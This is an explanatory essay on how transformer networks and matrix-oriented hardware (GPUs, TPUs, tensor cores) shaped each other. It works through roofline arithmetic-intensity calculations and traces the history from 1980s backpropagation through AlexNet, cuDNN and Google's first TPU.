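# Transformers and matrix hardware: how each depends on the other, and whether the slower limits AI progress

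## Why neural networks need matrix throughput, memory bandwidth and fast links

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. To train one, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. The transformer, an architecture that researchers at Google introduced in 2017, underlies today's large language models. Like most networks before it, it spends most of its arithmetic on multiplying matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). Developers train and run such networks on graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images, and on purpose-built chips such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The networks and the chips developed together. Some people conclude that the chips made the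 networks possible, others that the chips determined which networks succeeded, and others that neither side can now get far ahead of the other. Judging these claims requires some idea of which operations a chip does quickly and which it does slowly, as their speeds can differ by more than a factor of 100.

### A layer as a matrix product

In a fully connected layer, every output is a weighted sum of every input. With D inputs and F outputs the weights form a D-by-F matrix, and working out the outputs takes D × F multiplications and nearly as many additions. Each such multiplication or addition counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP, so the layer costs about 2DF FLOP. (FLOP/s, with a slash, is the number done per second.)

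A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network represents each token as a list of D numbers, where D is several thousand. A computer usually has many tokens to process at once, so it can stack the lists for B tokens as the rows of a B-by-D matrix and multiply that by a D-by-F matrix of weights, which takes 2BDF FLOP. Training adds two more products per layer, one to find how the error depends on the layer's inputs and one for its weights. Nvidia, the main maker of GPUs for this work, describes all three steps as plain matrix-matrix multiplications. They are also dense, meaning that the chip uses every entry and doesn't skip zeros.

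Stacking tokens reduces how often the chip has to read the weights from memory. With 500 tokens in the stack, the chip reads the weight matrix once for all of them instead of once per token. The amount of arithmetic stays the same, because each token still needs 2DF FLOP.

### The parts of the chip and the cluster

A GPU consists mostly of many copies of one small processor, which Nvidia calls a streaming multiprocessor. The H200, a chip that Nvidia sells for AI data centres, has 132 of them, according to *Introduction to CUDA Performance Optimization* (Elafrou and Thomas Collignon, 2024). Each has 128 simple cores for 32-bit arithmetic and four matrix units, which are circuits that multiply small matrices (4 by 4, for example) in one instruction. Nvidia calls its matrix units tensor cores. The whole chip has 16,896 simple cores and 528 matrix units. For the closely related H100, Lockwood's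 public reference on supercomputer hardware lists 989 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s for the matrix units and 134 trillion for the simple cores. A program that cannot express its work as operations on matrix blocks can therefore reach at most about one seventh of the chip's peak 16-bit speed.

Matrix instructions are more efficient largely because they spread overhead across many operations. In the talk *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist put the energy of fetching and decoding an instruction and fetching its operands at about 30 picojoules (Dally, 2023). That is 20 times the energy of a 16-bit multiply-add. A matrix instruction does so much arithmetic at once that the same overhead adds only 22% to its energy use.

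All this arithmetic needs numbers to work on, and they come from several layers of memory. Each multiprocessor in the H200 has 256 KiB of its own, and all of them share a 50 MB cache. Everything else, including the weights, sits beside the processor in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips with a very wide connection, 1,024 bits per stack. Stanford CS149 (2025), a university course on parallel computing, traces HBM on Nvidia's chips from 720 GB/s on the P100 of 2016 to 3.2 TB/s on the H100 of 2022. Distance costs energy as well as time. In Dally's figures a 32-bit multiplication takes 3.7 picojoules, reading a 32-bit number from a small memory next to the circuit takes 5, and reading it from ordinary memory off the chip takes 640. (Those values describe an older 45-nanometre process and not HBM, so the ordering is more reliable than the numbers.)

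One chip is seldom enough for a large model. About 40 billion 16-bit weights would fill the H100's 80 GB of HBM, and Dally estimated that a single copy of GPT-4's parameters fills 20 GPUs. Chips that share a model exchange data over two kinds of connection. A scale-up link is a very fast connection among a small group of chips. Nvidia's version, NVLink, gives each H100 900 GB/s, counting both directions. A scale-out network, often InfiniBand, joins those groups into a cluster. The eight-GPU server that Dally described has one 400-gigabit port per GPU, which provides 50 GB/s each way, a ninth of NVLink's bandwidth in each direction. But according to Dally, InfiniBand can connect tens of thousands of GPUs, compared with 256 for NVLink.

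Much of the traffic takes one of two forms. In an all-reduce, every chip contributes a set of numbers and receives the sum. In an all-to-all, each chip sends different data to every other chip.

### The roofline rule

Given a chip and an operation, a short calculation shows whether arithmetic or data movement will set the pace. It needs the operation's arithmetic intensity, which is the number of FLOP it performs per byte moved to or from memory. A well-written program fetches the next data while it computes on the last, so the slower of the two activities determines the total time. The attainable speed is then

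$$\text{FLOP/s} = \min(\text{peak FLOP/s},\ \text{arithmetic intensity} \times \text{memory bandwidth}).$$

Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson of Berkeley introduced this as the roofline model in 2009. On a graph of speed against intensity, the line rises with a slope set by the bandwidth, then runs flat at the peak, like one side of a roof. ATPESC (2026), a supercomputing course at Argonne National Laboratory, calls the intensity at the corner the "machine balance". Bandwidth limits operations below that intensity (memory-bound), and arithmetic speed limits those above it (compute-bound).

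Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, but the chip reaches that speed only if half the entries in a matrix are zeros in a fixed pattern. Without that condition, Nvidia's figure is about 989 trillion. Dividing this by the memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s gives a balance of about 295 FLOP per byte, so every 16-bit number that arrives from HBM has to take part in nearly 600 operations to keep the matrix units busy.

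Large matrix products meet that condition easily. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes 2n³ FLOP. At two bytes per entry, reading both inputs and writing the result moves 3 × 2n² bytes, so the intensity is n/3 FLOP per byte. This passes 295 when n is about 890, and above that size the H100 can in principle run at its peak arithmetic rate. At n = 8,192, the arithmetic takes 1.1 milliseconds and the memory traffic takes 0.12, so memory bandwidth does not limit the speed.

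When an 8,192-by-8,192 matrix is multiplied by a single vector, the FLOP count falls to 2n², but the chip must still read all n² weights, or 2n² bytes, so the intensity drops to about 1 FLOP per byte. The arithmetic takes 0.14 microseconds, while reading the weights from memory takes 40. The chip therefore reaches only about 3.35 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.3% of its peak, and a larger matrix does not improve this.

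Real layers fall between these cases, and the number of tokens in the stack decides where. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of an online textbook by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, derives the general formula for the layer described above:

$$\text{intensity} = \frac{BDF}{BD + DF + BF}.$$

When B is much smaller than D and F, the intensity is roughly B. As a rule of thumb, a 16-bit layer becomes compute-bound at about 240 tokens per copy of the weights on one of Google's TPUs and closer to 300 on an H100. Nvidia's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* lists an intensity of 315 for a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs at a batch size of 512, falling to 1 at a batch size of one.

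The threshold rises when a chip's peak arithmetic rate grows faster than its memory bandwidth. Nvidia's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* gives the example of a matrix product with dimensions 8,192 by 128 by 8,192 and an intensity of 124 operations per byte. Under the roofline model, this product can reach at most 89% of peak on the older V100, whose balance is 139 operations per byte, and at most 42% on the H100. It still runs 3.7 times faster on the H100 because memory bandwidth rose by that factor, but peak arithmetic rose nearly eightfold, and the product cannot use the rest of that increase.

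Some steps in a network do too little arithmetic per byte of data moved to keep even the ordinary cores that run them busy. On an H100, those cores need an intensity of about 40 operations per byte. The ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has an intensity of 0.25, and layer normalisation, which rescales a token's list of numbers, stays below 10. Programmers therefore fuse such steps into the same kernel (a GPU program that carries out one or a few operations) as a neighbouring matrix product, so that the intermediate results don't have to be written to HBM and read back.

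The roofline is an upper bound. According to How To Scale Your Model, Nvidia's H100 and B200 usually achieve 80 to 85% of their stated peak. The formula also assumes that the chip reads each input exactly once, but a GPU reads inputs repeatedly when it multiplies large matrices. It divides the result into tiles, typically 256 by 128 entries at the largest, and each multiprocessor reads the inputs for its own tile. A tile of that size has an intensity of only about 85 by itself. The shared cache makes up the difference by serving most of the repeated reads, so a chip with the same HBM but no large on-chip memory would fall well short of these figures.

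Even so, the rule predicts some results that a FLOP count alone gets wrong. In *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), Gholami, Yao and colleagues timed BERT-Base and GPT-2, two transformers of similar size and total FLOP, on one token sequence at a time. BERT-Base processes all the tokens of a text together, in matrix-matrix products, while GPT-2 generates text one token at a time, in matrix-vector products. GPT-2 took much longer at every sequence length, and longer even than BERT-Large, which does more arithmetic. They ran the test on an Intel processor, not a GPU. A GPU's balance point is far higher, so the penalty there should, if anything, be worse.

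The same calculation works for links, counting the bytes sent between chips. How To Scale Your Model considers two chips that split a matrix product along its inner dimension D. Each chip does half the arithmetic and gets a partial sum for every entry of the result. The chips must then exchange and add these sums, an operation called an all-reduce. Each chip performs BDF FLOP and sends 2BF bytes, so the intensity with respect to the link is D/2 FLOP per byte. For two H100s connected by NVLink, at 450 GB/s each way, the arithmetic takes longer than the communication once D exceeds about 4,400. Over one 400-gigabit network port, D would have to exceed about 39,600. The textbook treats widths somewhat above 8,000 as typical of transformers, which is enough for NVLink but far too small for the network port. Adding tokens to the batch does not help, because B cancels out.

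### How unevenly the parts have improved

The balance point used to be lower. Gholami and colleagues compared server hardware over about 20 years, starting with the 1990s machine that Yann LeCun's group used to train LeNet-5, an early network for reading digits. Peak compute rose 60,000-fold, while memory bandwidth rose 100-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips rose 30-fold. Every two years, that is a factor of 3.0 for compute, 1.6 for memory and 1.4 for links. An operation that kept both the arithmetic units and the memory of the old machine busy would need to do about 600 times as much arithmetic per byte to keep both busy on the new one.

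That overstates the change somewhat. Part of the gain in peak compute comes from shorter numbers, which also take fewer bytes to move. Gholami and colleagues credit 16-bit arithmetic with more than a tenfold increase in peak compute. A fairer measure is how large square matrices must be for a chip to reach its peak when each entry has as many bits as the arithmetic uses. The table gives this size for Nvidia's recent chips.

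| Chip | Number width | Peak dense FLOP/s (trillions) | HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | FLOP per byte needed | Smallest n for peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 16-bit | 125 | 0.9 | 139 | 417 |
| A100 | 16-bit | 312 | 2.04 | 153 | 459 |
| H100 | 16-bit | 989 | 3.35 | 295 | 886 |
| H200 | 16-bit | 989 | 4.8 | 206 | 618 |
| B200 | 16-bit | 2,250 | 8 | 281 | 844 |
| Rubin | 16-bit | 4,000 | 22 | 182 | 545 |
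| B200 | 4-bit | 9,000 | 8 | 1,125 | 844 |
| Rubin | 4-bit | 35,000 | 22 | 1,591 | 1,193 |

The last two columns are calculated from the ones before them. The B200 figures come from Lockwood. Rubin is the generation after the B200, and its 16-bit and memory figures come from an Nvidia table reproduced in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years*. Its 4-bit training speed comes directly from Nvidia. CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a cloud vendor's page, describes that speed as dense and gives the B200's 4-bit speed as 10,000 trillion operations per second, which would raise the B200's n to about 940.

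At 16 bits, the gap between arithmetic and memory bandwidth widened sharply up to the H100 and has not widened since. The H200 is the same processor with faster memory, and Rubin increased memory bandwidth by a larger factor than 16-bit arithmetic. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* similarly found that, after adjusting for the width of the numbers, the arithmetic intensity a program needs stayed about the same in the B200's generation. Link bandwidth has also kept pace with arithmetic over this short period. NVLink went from 900 GB/s on the H100 to 1,800 on the B200 and 3,600 on Rubin, a fourfold rise, the same as in 16-bit arithmetic.

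Rubin's extra arithmetic speed is in low-precision formats. From the B200 to Rubin, 4-bit speed rose nearly fourfold while memory bandwidth rose less than threefold, so the square matrix needed to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy grew from 844 to 1,193 on a side. The long divergence between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth that Gholami and colleagues measured has therefore paused for networks that compute in 16 bits, but it continues for networks that can use 4-bit numbers.

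### Three claims about chips and networks

Writers on the history of AI often treat three separate claims as one, and these facts support some of the claims better than others.

The enabling claim is that hardware makes an architecture practical. On this view, nobody could have trained the transformer at a useful size without fast enough matrix arithmetic. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025), in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, think many current models would be impractical without specialised hardware because of cost, delay or energy use. This is the least controversial of the claims, but it is weak because it could be true even if the same chips had enabled many other designs equally well.

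The selection claim is that hardware influences which architectures researchers adopt by favouring some over others. The roofline shows how this can happen. Suppose two designs learn equally well per FLOP, but one consists of large matrix products and the other has an arithmetic intensity of 30 FLOPs per byte. On an H100, the second runs at a tenth of peak. The first therefore gets up to ten times as much training in the same number of chip-hours, and anyone who compares the finished models will conclude that the first design is better. The computer scientist Sara Hooker named this the hardware lottery.

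Gholami and colleagues offer some evidence for selection, though they don't show that a better design lost. They say that graph neural networks, an alternative that processes data about connected objects, are often memory-bound and cannot use current accelerators efficiently. They also observe that each time GPU memory grew, researchers designed new models to fill it, although they concede many counterexamples at large companies with the staff to spread a model over many chips.

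Hardware certainly influences small design choices. Nvidia's guide to matrix multiplication gives the example of an A100 computing a result with 2,304 rows. With 1,536 columns, the work divides into exactly 108 tiles, one for each multiprocessor. Adding eight columns creates nine more tiles, which need a second pass, and the speed roughly halves. A designer who knows this would avoid 1,544 columns. It is much harder to establish whether the same pressure decides between whole families of architecture.

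The limiting claim is that AI capability grows only as fast as the slower of hardware and algorithms. Dally made the hardware half of this claim in 2023, when he titled a slide "Deep Learning is Gated by Hardware" and concluded that the field's progress "is limited by hardware". His evidence was a chart of the compute used to train well-known models, from the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 to GPT-3 in 2020, with an estimate for GPT-4. The chart shows that developers used far more compute as it became available. It cannot show what they would have achieved with less, or whether a lack of money or ideas sometimes held them back instead. Dally's employer sells this hardware, but that doesn't make his claim wrong.

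Matrix hardware, in turn, is worth buying only if architectures use it. An H100 that spends its time multiplying matrices by single vectors runs at 0.3% of its rated speed. Xu and colleagues make the same point about TPUs and similar processors, whose energy advantage shrinks when the workload departs from the shapes the designers assumed. Chipmakers evidently see this dependence too. Nvidia gave the H100's generation a "transformer engine", circuitry and software made specifically for transformers, betting that customers would keep using them.

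A roofline sets a strict limit only for a fixed program on a fixed chip. Progress across the whole field may not be limited so strictly by the slower of algorithms and hardware, because people rewrite programs. Gholami and colleagues describe rematerialisation, in which the computer discards intermediate results during training and recomputes them when it needs them. This cuts the memory requirement by up to five times for about 20% more arithmetic. How To Scale Your Model shows that storing the weights in 8 bits while computing in 16 halves the number of tokens a TPU needs to become compute-bound, from 240 to 120. In both cases a change to the algorithm made up for part of a hardware shortage. How strictly the slower of the two limits progress depends on how much of a shortage researchers can make up in this way, and what they give up to do so. Finding out takes experiments that vary the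 algorithm and the amount of compute separately, because a calculation about one chip is not enough.

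## 1986–2014: neural networks wait for parallel hardware and find it in graphics chips

Researchers had worked out most of the components of deep neural networks by the end of the 1980s. In 1986, David Rumelhart and colleagues popularized backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in a network's output to find how to adjust each weight. Convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights across an image to find patterns, date from 1982, and Yann LeCun's group trained them with backpropagation in 1989. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that the field did not accept deep networks as a promising direction until about 2012, largely because the available hardware was poorly suited to them.

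Her argument starts with the CPU, an ordinary computer's general-purpose processor. A CPU can carry out any sequence of complex instructions, but only a few at once, and all its data pass through a single channel to memory. Hooker says that training on CPUs quickly exhausted the memory bandwidth and that nobody could train networks with many layers this way. Some researchers were asking for massively parallel machines by the early 1980s. Chipmakers had little reason to build them, because transistor counts doubled about every two years and the next ordinary CPU would soon overtake a special design.

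A few special machines were built, but in Hooker's account most of them, including the Connection Machine of 1985 and Japan's fifth-generation computer project, suited programs written in Lisp and Prolog, the languages of logic-based AI. Engineers later designed some chips for neural networks, but each revision needed expensive custom silicon and there was no consumer market to pay for it. Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, one of whom had been through several such projects, described similar problems in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005). They wrote that dedicated hardware "most often ends up in disaster" because it was expensive, unreliable, poorly documented and obsolete within a few years.

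Hooker's explanation of the CPU's weakness is too simple. By the roofline rule, the memory channel did slow networks that learned from one example at a time, but with larger batches the main problem was that a CPU had too few arithmetic units.

### Programming a graphics chip

Computer games created the mass market that parallel hardware had lacked. To draw a picture, a GPU runs the same short calculation for many pixels, so GPU designers devote more of the chip's transistors to arithmetic, and fewer to caches and control circuits, than CPU designers do. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) explains how this works on the GeForce GTX 280, a consumer card with 30 multiprocessors of 8 cores each. A program runs as thousands of threads, which all follow the same instructions on different data. Each thread might compute one entry of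 a matrix, for example. The programmer groups the threads into blocks, and the chip assigns each block to a multiprocessor, where its threads can share 16 KB of very fast memory and wait for one another. When a block is waiting for data from the card's main memory, the multiprocessor switches to another block that is ready to run. With enough threads, it loses little time to waiting.

Until 2007, programmers could use graphics chips only by translating their calculations into drawing operations, according to *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010). Steinkraus and his co-authors did this for a two-layer network. They stored each matrix as a rectangle of pixels. To add two matrices, they had the GPU draw a triangle, clipped to a rectangle, with the two matrices as surface textures. A short program called a pixel shader then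 set each pixel's colour value to the sum of the two texture values at that point. A shader could not read the results for neighbouring pixels, so summing a row of products, the basic step of a network layer, took one pass to multiply and several more to add. Training the network took about twenty different shaders.

The speedup was modest. With 1,000 hidden units, an Nvidia card trained the network 3.3 times as fast as a basic CPU program. But Intel's optimised maths library made the CPU 2.2 times as fast, so the GPU was only about 1.5 times as fast as good CPU code, and with 200 hidden units it was slower. A card from ATI, Nvidia's competitor, was faster than the Nvidia card, but its 24-bit arithmetic roughly doubled the network's error rate.

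In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let people program its GPUs in a language similar to C instead of expressing their computations in terms of triangles and textures. Threads in a block could now share data, so a single kernel could compute a whole weighted sum. Researchers could also call a linear algebra library for the GPU, as Raina and his co-authors did.

### The first large speed-ups

Part of the early gain came from better algorithms and did not require a GPU. Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, rewrote each convolutional layer as a matrix product. With an optimised library, this made their networks 2.4 to 3.0 times faster on a CPU. A GPU version, still written in pixel shaders, was 3.1 to 4.1 times faster than the original, or about a third faster than the optimised CPU version.

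The gains after CUDA were much larger. Raina and colleagues trained deep belief networks, which learn from unlabelled data one layer at a time, and compared the GTX 280 with a dual-core CPU running optimised code. The GPU was 12.9 times faster on the smallest layer and 72.6 times faster on the largest, which had 45 million weights. It processed a million examples through the largest layer in 29 minutes, compared with 35 hours for the CPU. Their timings suggest that the speedup grew mostly because the CPU became less efficient on larger layers, although they attribute it to the GPU's efficiency with large matrices. A layer of 2,304 by 16,000 had 8.8 times as many weights as one of 1,024 by 4,096, and it took the GPU 7.5 times as long and the CPU 31 times as long. A network built from many small matrices ran only about 10 times faster on the GPU.

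Cireşan and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of hardware by itself. They trained plain fully connected networks with ordinary backpropagation, both from the 1980s, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. A GTX 280 graphics card ran the training steps 40 times faster than a CPU. Their best network, with 12 million weights, took 114.5 hours to train, which would have been about six months at the CPU's speed. It misread 35 of 10,000 test digits, compared with 39 for the best earlier result, which used a more complicated method. The researchers concluded that better hardware may matter more than better algorithms.

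This is good evidence that backpropagation in deep networks had mainly lacked computing time, at least on this task. But CPUs had not held the field back by much here, since a convolutional network had misread only 40 digits in 2003, before CUDA existed. Both that work and Cireşan's group slightly deformed the training images to produce an almost endless supply of new ones.

### AlexNet

MNIST was an easy test by then. In 2011 the same group trained convolutional networks on a GPU and reported, in *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, the best published results on NORB and CIFAR10, two sets of small object images. A result on ImageNet, a collection of 15 million labelled photographs, changed most people's minds a year later. ImageNet's annual contest used about 1.2 million of the photographs for training, in 1,000 categories. A program could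 name five categories for each test image, and the organisers counted an error if none was correct. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that a variant of their network, now known as AlexNet, had an error rate of 15.3% in the 2012 contest, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

The memory of consumer graphics cards influenced which neurons in AlexNet were connected. The network had 60 million weights in five convolutional and three fully connected layers, and it trained for five to six days on two GTX 580s with 3 GB of memory each. It was too big for one card, so its designers put half of each convolutional layer's filters (small grids of weights) on each card. To limit traffic between the cards, they connected filters in the second, fourth and fifth layers only to outputs stored on the same card. Each second-layer filter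 therefore received 48 of the first layer's 96 outputs. The third layer and the fully connected layers took input from both cards.

The second card made little difference to accuracy. It reduced the error rate by 1.2 percentage points compared with a one-GPU network that had half as many filters in most convolutional layers, whereas AlexNet won by 10.9 points. Having a GPU at all mattered much more, because if a CPU had been 40 times slower, as in Cireşan's experiment, training would have taken at least seven months.

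Several of AlexNet's other ingredients were unrelated to chips. Its neurons used the ReLU function, which on a smaller network reached the same training error in a sixth of the iterations needed with the traditional function. Krizhevsky and colleagues say that they could not have experimented with such large networks without it. They also trained on random crops and mirror images of the photographs, and at each step they randomly switched off half the neurons in two layers, a method called dropout. When either of these methods was left out, the network overfitted substantially, meaning it learned the training images too closely to do well on new ones.

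### The "cat" network on 16,000 cores and on 12 GPUs

In 2012 Quoc Le and colleagues at Google trained a network of over a billion weights on unlabelled images from YouTube, using 16,000 CPU cores in 1,000 machines for a few days. Some of its neurons learned to respond to faces or to cats. A year later Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, obtained similar results in a couple of days with three servers. Each server had two quad-core CPUs and four GTX 680 GPUs, for a total of 24 CPU cores and 12 GPUs. (Hooker gives "two CPU cores and four GPUs", which is less than one of these servers.) The Register (2013) put the cost at about $1 million for Google's equipment and $20,000 for the GPU system. The $20,000 probably covers only the three servers, because spread over the full cluster of 16 it would be only $1,250 per four-GPU server.

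The 12 GPUs had less than a tenth of the peak arithmetic speed of Google's 16,000 CPU cores. Each GPU could do about 1 trillion FLOP/s, so the 12 together equalled 16,000 cores running at 0.75 billion FLOP/s each, and a CPU core of that time had a peak more than ten times higher. Google's cluster must have left most of its capacity unused, probably because its 1,000 machines spent so much time exchanging data. Coates and colleagues estimated that copying a network's 250 million weights over ordinary Ethernet would take at least 8 seconds, while a GPU needed only milliseconds of computation per image. They therefore bought InfiniBand links.

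They also changed the network to suit the GPU. Each neuron in Google's design applied its own weights to a small window of the image, so most entries of the full weight matrix were zero. Code for such sparse matrices was slow, and their first attempt reached 300 billion FLOP/s, under a third of the card's peak. They then gave blocks of neurons the same window, which turned the layer into a set of smaller dense matrix products that ran at 700 to 885 billion FLOP/s. The neurons still learned to recognise faces with 88% accuracy, compared with 65% for guessing.

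More computing power did not help beyond this point. The researchers used all 16 servers to train a network with 11 billion weights, but its best neurons recognised faces, bodies and cats less accurately than those of the smaller network.

### Convolution becomes matrix multiplication

Coates and his co-authors suggested that others could package code like theirs into a library. The following year, one of the co-authors, Bryan Catanzaro, helped write a paper describing such a library. *cuDNN* (Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) presented Nvidia's ready-made GPU routines for neural networks, the most important of which was convolution.

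A convolutional layer slides each filter across an image, and at each position it multiplies the filter's weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. That is a weighted sum, so many of them together can form a matrix product. Suppose there are K filters, each covering R by S pixels in C channels (such as red, green and blue), and that each fits into P by Q positions on each of N images. Write the weights of each filter as one row of a matrix, and copy the pixels under each position into one column of another. Then

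$$\underbrace{F}_{K \times CRS}\;\underbrace{D}_{CRS \times NPQ} = \underbrace{O}_{K \times NPQ}.$$

For example, multiplying a 2-by-12 matrix by a 12-by-4 matrix applies two 2-by-2 filters to three channels at four positions and produces all eight outputs.

Neighbouring filter positions overlap, so D contains up to R × S copies of each pixel. One of Nvidia's test layers applies 9-by-9 filters to 128 images with 64 by 64 pixels and 96 channels. In 32-bit numbers, the input takes 0.2 GB, but D would take 12.5 GB, about four times the memory of one of AlexNet's cards. Nvidia's routine therefore never builds D in full. A GPU multiplies large matrices one tile at a time, so the routine calculates which pixels belong in each tile and copies them straight into on-chip memory.

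Before this, each group that wrote neural network software had to write its own convolution code and optimise it again for each new GPU. Chetlur and colleagues showed that the same program reached 23 to 35% of peak speed on one Nvidia card and 30 to 51% on a card of the next generation. Replacing the convolution code in Caffe, a popular software package, with theirs made a standard network 36% faster, even though Caffe already ran on GPUs. People could now train an ordinary convolutional network without writing parallel code, but anyone who invented a different kind of layer still had to write the code for it. The survey *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that software for both CPUs and GPUs often ran convolutional and fully connected layers as matrix multiplications.

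### Whether hardware was the deciding cause

The evidence from this period supports the claim that hardware enabled progress in neural networks, though GPUs mainly made large networks affordable. Google had shown that CPUs could train one, but it used 1,000 machines. A university group could afford the two consumer graphics cards needed to train a network of AlexNet's size, so many more people could try ideas.

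It is harder to show that better hardware would have made deep networks succeed in the 1990s. Labelled image collections long held only tens of thousands of pictures, and Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in 2012 that collecting millions had only recently become possible. A network of AlexNet's size needed a dataset as large as ImageNet, and even then it needed dropout to limit overfitting. Faster chips in 1990 might have led researchers to collect data and find such methods sooner, but that is a guess.

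The selection claim also requires an explanation of why the alternatives lost. In 2005 Steinkraus and colleagues ruled out several other methods for the GPU, including decision trees and support vector machines (then the main competitor to neural networks), because these needed too much memory access. This poor fit with the hardware may have put people off these methods, as the hardware lottery would suggest. But Catanzaro and two colleagues were training support vector machines on GPUs by 2008, before most of the neural-network results described here, so poor fit can't be the whole reason that these methods lost to deep networks on ImageNet.

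Hooker concedes that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and no one can test how neural networks would have developed if researchers had had GPUs in the 1990s. Her more recent examples, such as capsule networks and pruning, are easier to examine because researchers can still run them on several kinds of chip and measure how much a poor match between method and hardware hurts performance.

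## 2015–2018: matrix units and the transformer appear separately and prove to fit

The GPUs that trained AlexNet did their matrix arithmetic on the same simple cores that coloured pixels. From 2015 Google, and then Nvidia, added circuits to their data-centre chips that only multiplied matrices. In June 2017 a team at Google published the transformer, which could keep such circuits much busier than the networks it replaced could. The dates, and the networks people were running at the time, suggest that neither the circuits nor the transformer was designed for the other.

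### Google's first TPU

Google began its chip project after forecasting in 2013 that it would need twice as many data centres to run its speech recognition networks if people used voice search for three minutes a day (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, 2017). Engineers designed, built and deployed the first TPU in 15 months, and it was in service by 2015. It only ran networks that were already trained, and Google bought GPUs to train them.

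The TPU does most of its arithmetic in a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers for 8-bit integers, 65,536 in all. Each does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, so at 700 million cycles a second the grid reaches 92 trillion operations a second.

The grid is a systolic array, in which numbers pass from each multiplier to its neighbours in step with the clock. Each multiplier first loads one weight from a 256-by-256 block and keeps it. Inputs then enter from the left, one for each row. In every cycle, a multiplier multiplies its input by its weight and adds the product to a running sum from the multiplier above. It passes the input to the right and the sum down. A sum that reaches the bottom contains 256 products and is the weighted sum used in a fully connected layer. Inputs for successive rows enter one cycle apart so that each meets the right sum. Once the grid is full, 256 results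 leave it every cycle.

Google chose this layout because reading a large on-chip memory takes much more power than arithmetic, and the layout uses each input in 256 multiplications after reading it once. The layout also saves space. *AI, Native Supercomputing and the Revival of Moore's Law* (Lu, 2017) points out that a systolic array packs multipliers more densely than a GPU, because each cell is little more than a multiplier and some storage. Control circuits take up only 2% of the TPU.

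Supplying the weights was harder. A block takes up 64 KB, and the TPU's weight memory delivered 34 GB/s, so the next block took about 1,350 cycles to arrive. To stay busy in the meantime, the grid needed 1,350 rows of input for the block it already had. Google's services could not collect that many, because users were waiting for answers and one application had to respond within 7 milliseconds. Jouppi and colleagues measured two networks of each type that the TPUs were running in July 2016. (A multilayer perceptron is a plain stack of fully connected layers, and the LSTM, a network for sequences, is explained below.)

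| Network type | Share of TPU workload | Multiply-adds per byte of weights | Trillion operations/s (peak 92) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptrons | 61% | 200 and 168 | 12.3 and 9.7 |
| LSTMs | 29% | 64 and 96 | 3.7 and 2.8 |
| Convolutional networks | 5% | 2,888 and 1,750 | 86.0 and 14.1 |

The first LSTM used each weight for 64 rows. The roofline rule limited it to 64/1,350 of the peak, or 4.4 trillion operations a second, and it reached 3.7 trillion. The second LSTM did worse despite its larger batch, partly because its 600-by-600 matrices filled only 61% of the nine blocks they occupied. It ran 1.2 times as fast as on an Intel processor, whereas one of the perceptrons ran 41 times as fast.

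The TPU suited convolutional networks, which made up 5% of its work, much better than LSTMs, which made up 29%. In 2014, some people at Google had expected batches to be large enough for the chip to reach peak speed. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that the graphics memory of a contemporary Nvidia card would have made the chip 3.9 times faster on its actual mix of work, excluding time spent communicating with the host computer. A grid of 512 by 512 multipliers would have made it slightly slower.

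### Nvidia's tensor cores

Nvidia kept its general-purpose GPU and added many small matrix units. The P100 of 2016 had none. Its successor, the V100, belongs to a generation called Volta and has 640 tensor cores. In its white paper on the chip, Nvidia (2017) defines their operation as

$$D = A \times B + C,$$

where all four are 4-by-4 matrices. A and B hold 16-bit numbers, and the tensor core can add up their products in 32 bits. Each of the 16 results needs four multiply-adds, so one tensor core does 64 multiply-adds per cycle. With 640 of them at 1.53 billion cycles a second, counting two FLOP for each multiply-add, the peak is 125 trillion FLOP/s. The V100's ordinary cores reach 15.7 trillion in 32-bit arithmetic. Software builds large products out of the small ones.

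This was attractive because each instruction has an overhead of about 30 picojoules. *Logarithmic Numbers and Asynchronous Accumulators* (Dally, 2021) compares that overhead with the energy used by the arithmetic in four kinds of instruction.

| Instruction | Energy of the arithmetic (picojoules) | Overhead relative to the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-add | 1.5 | 2,000% |
| Four-element 16-bit dot product | 6 | 500% |
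| 16-bit matrix multiplication | 110 | 22% |
| 8-bit integer matrix multiplication | 160 | 16% |

(Thirty picojoules is 27% of 110, so some of these figures are rounded or come from slightly different estimates.) Suppose the 16-bit matrix instruction carries out the 64 multiply-adds of one 4-by-4 product. Doing them one at a time would use about 2,000 picojoules, nearly all of it overhead. The matrix instruction uses about 140, a fourteenth as much. Because a chip can only remove a limited amount of heat, which limits the energy it can use, it can do far more arithmetic with matrix instructions.

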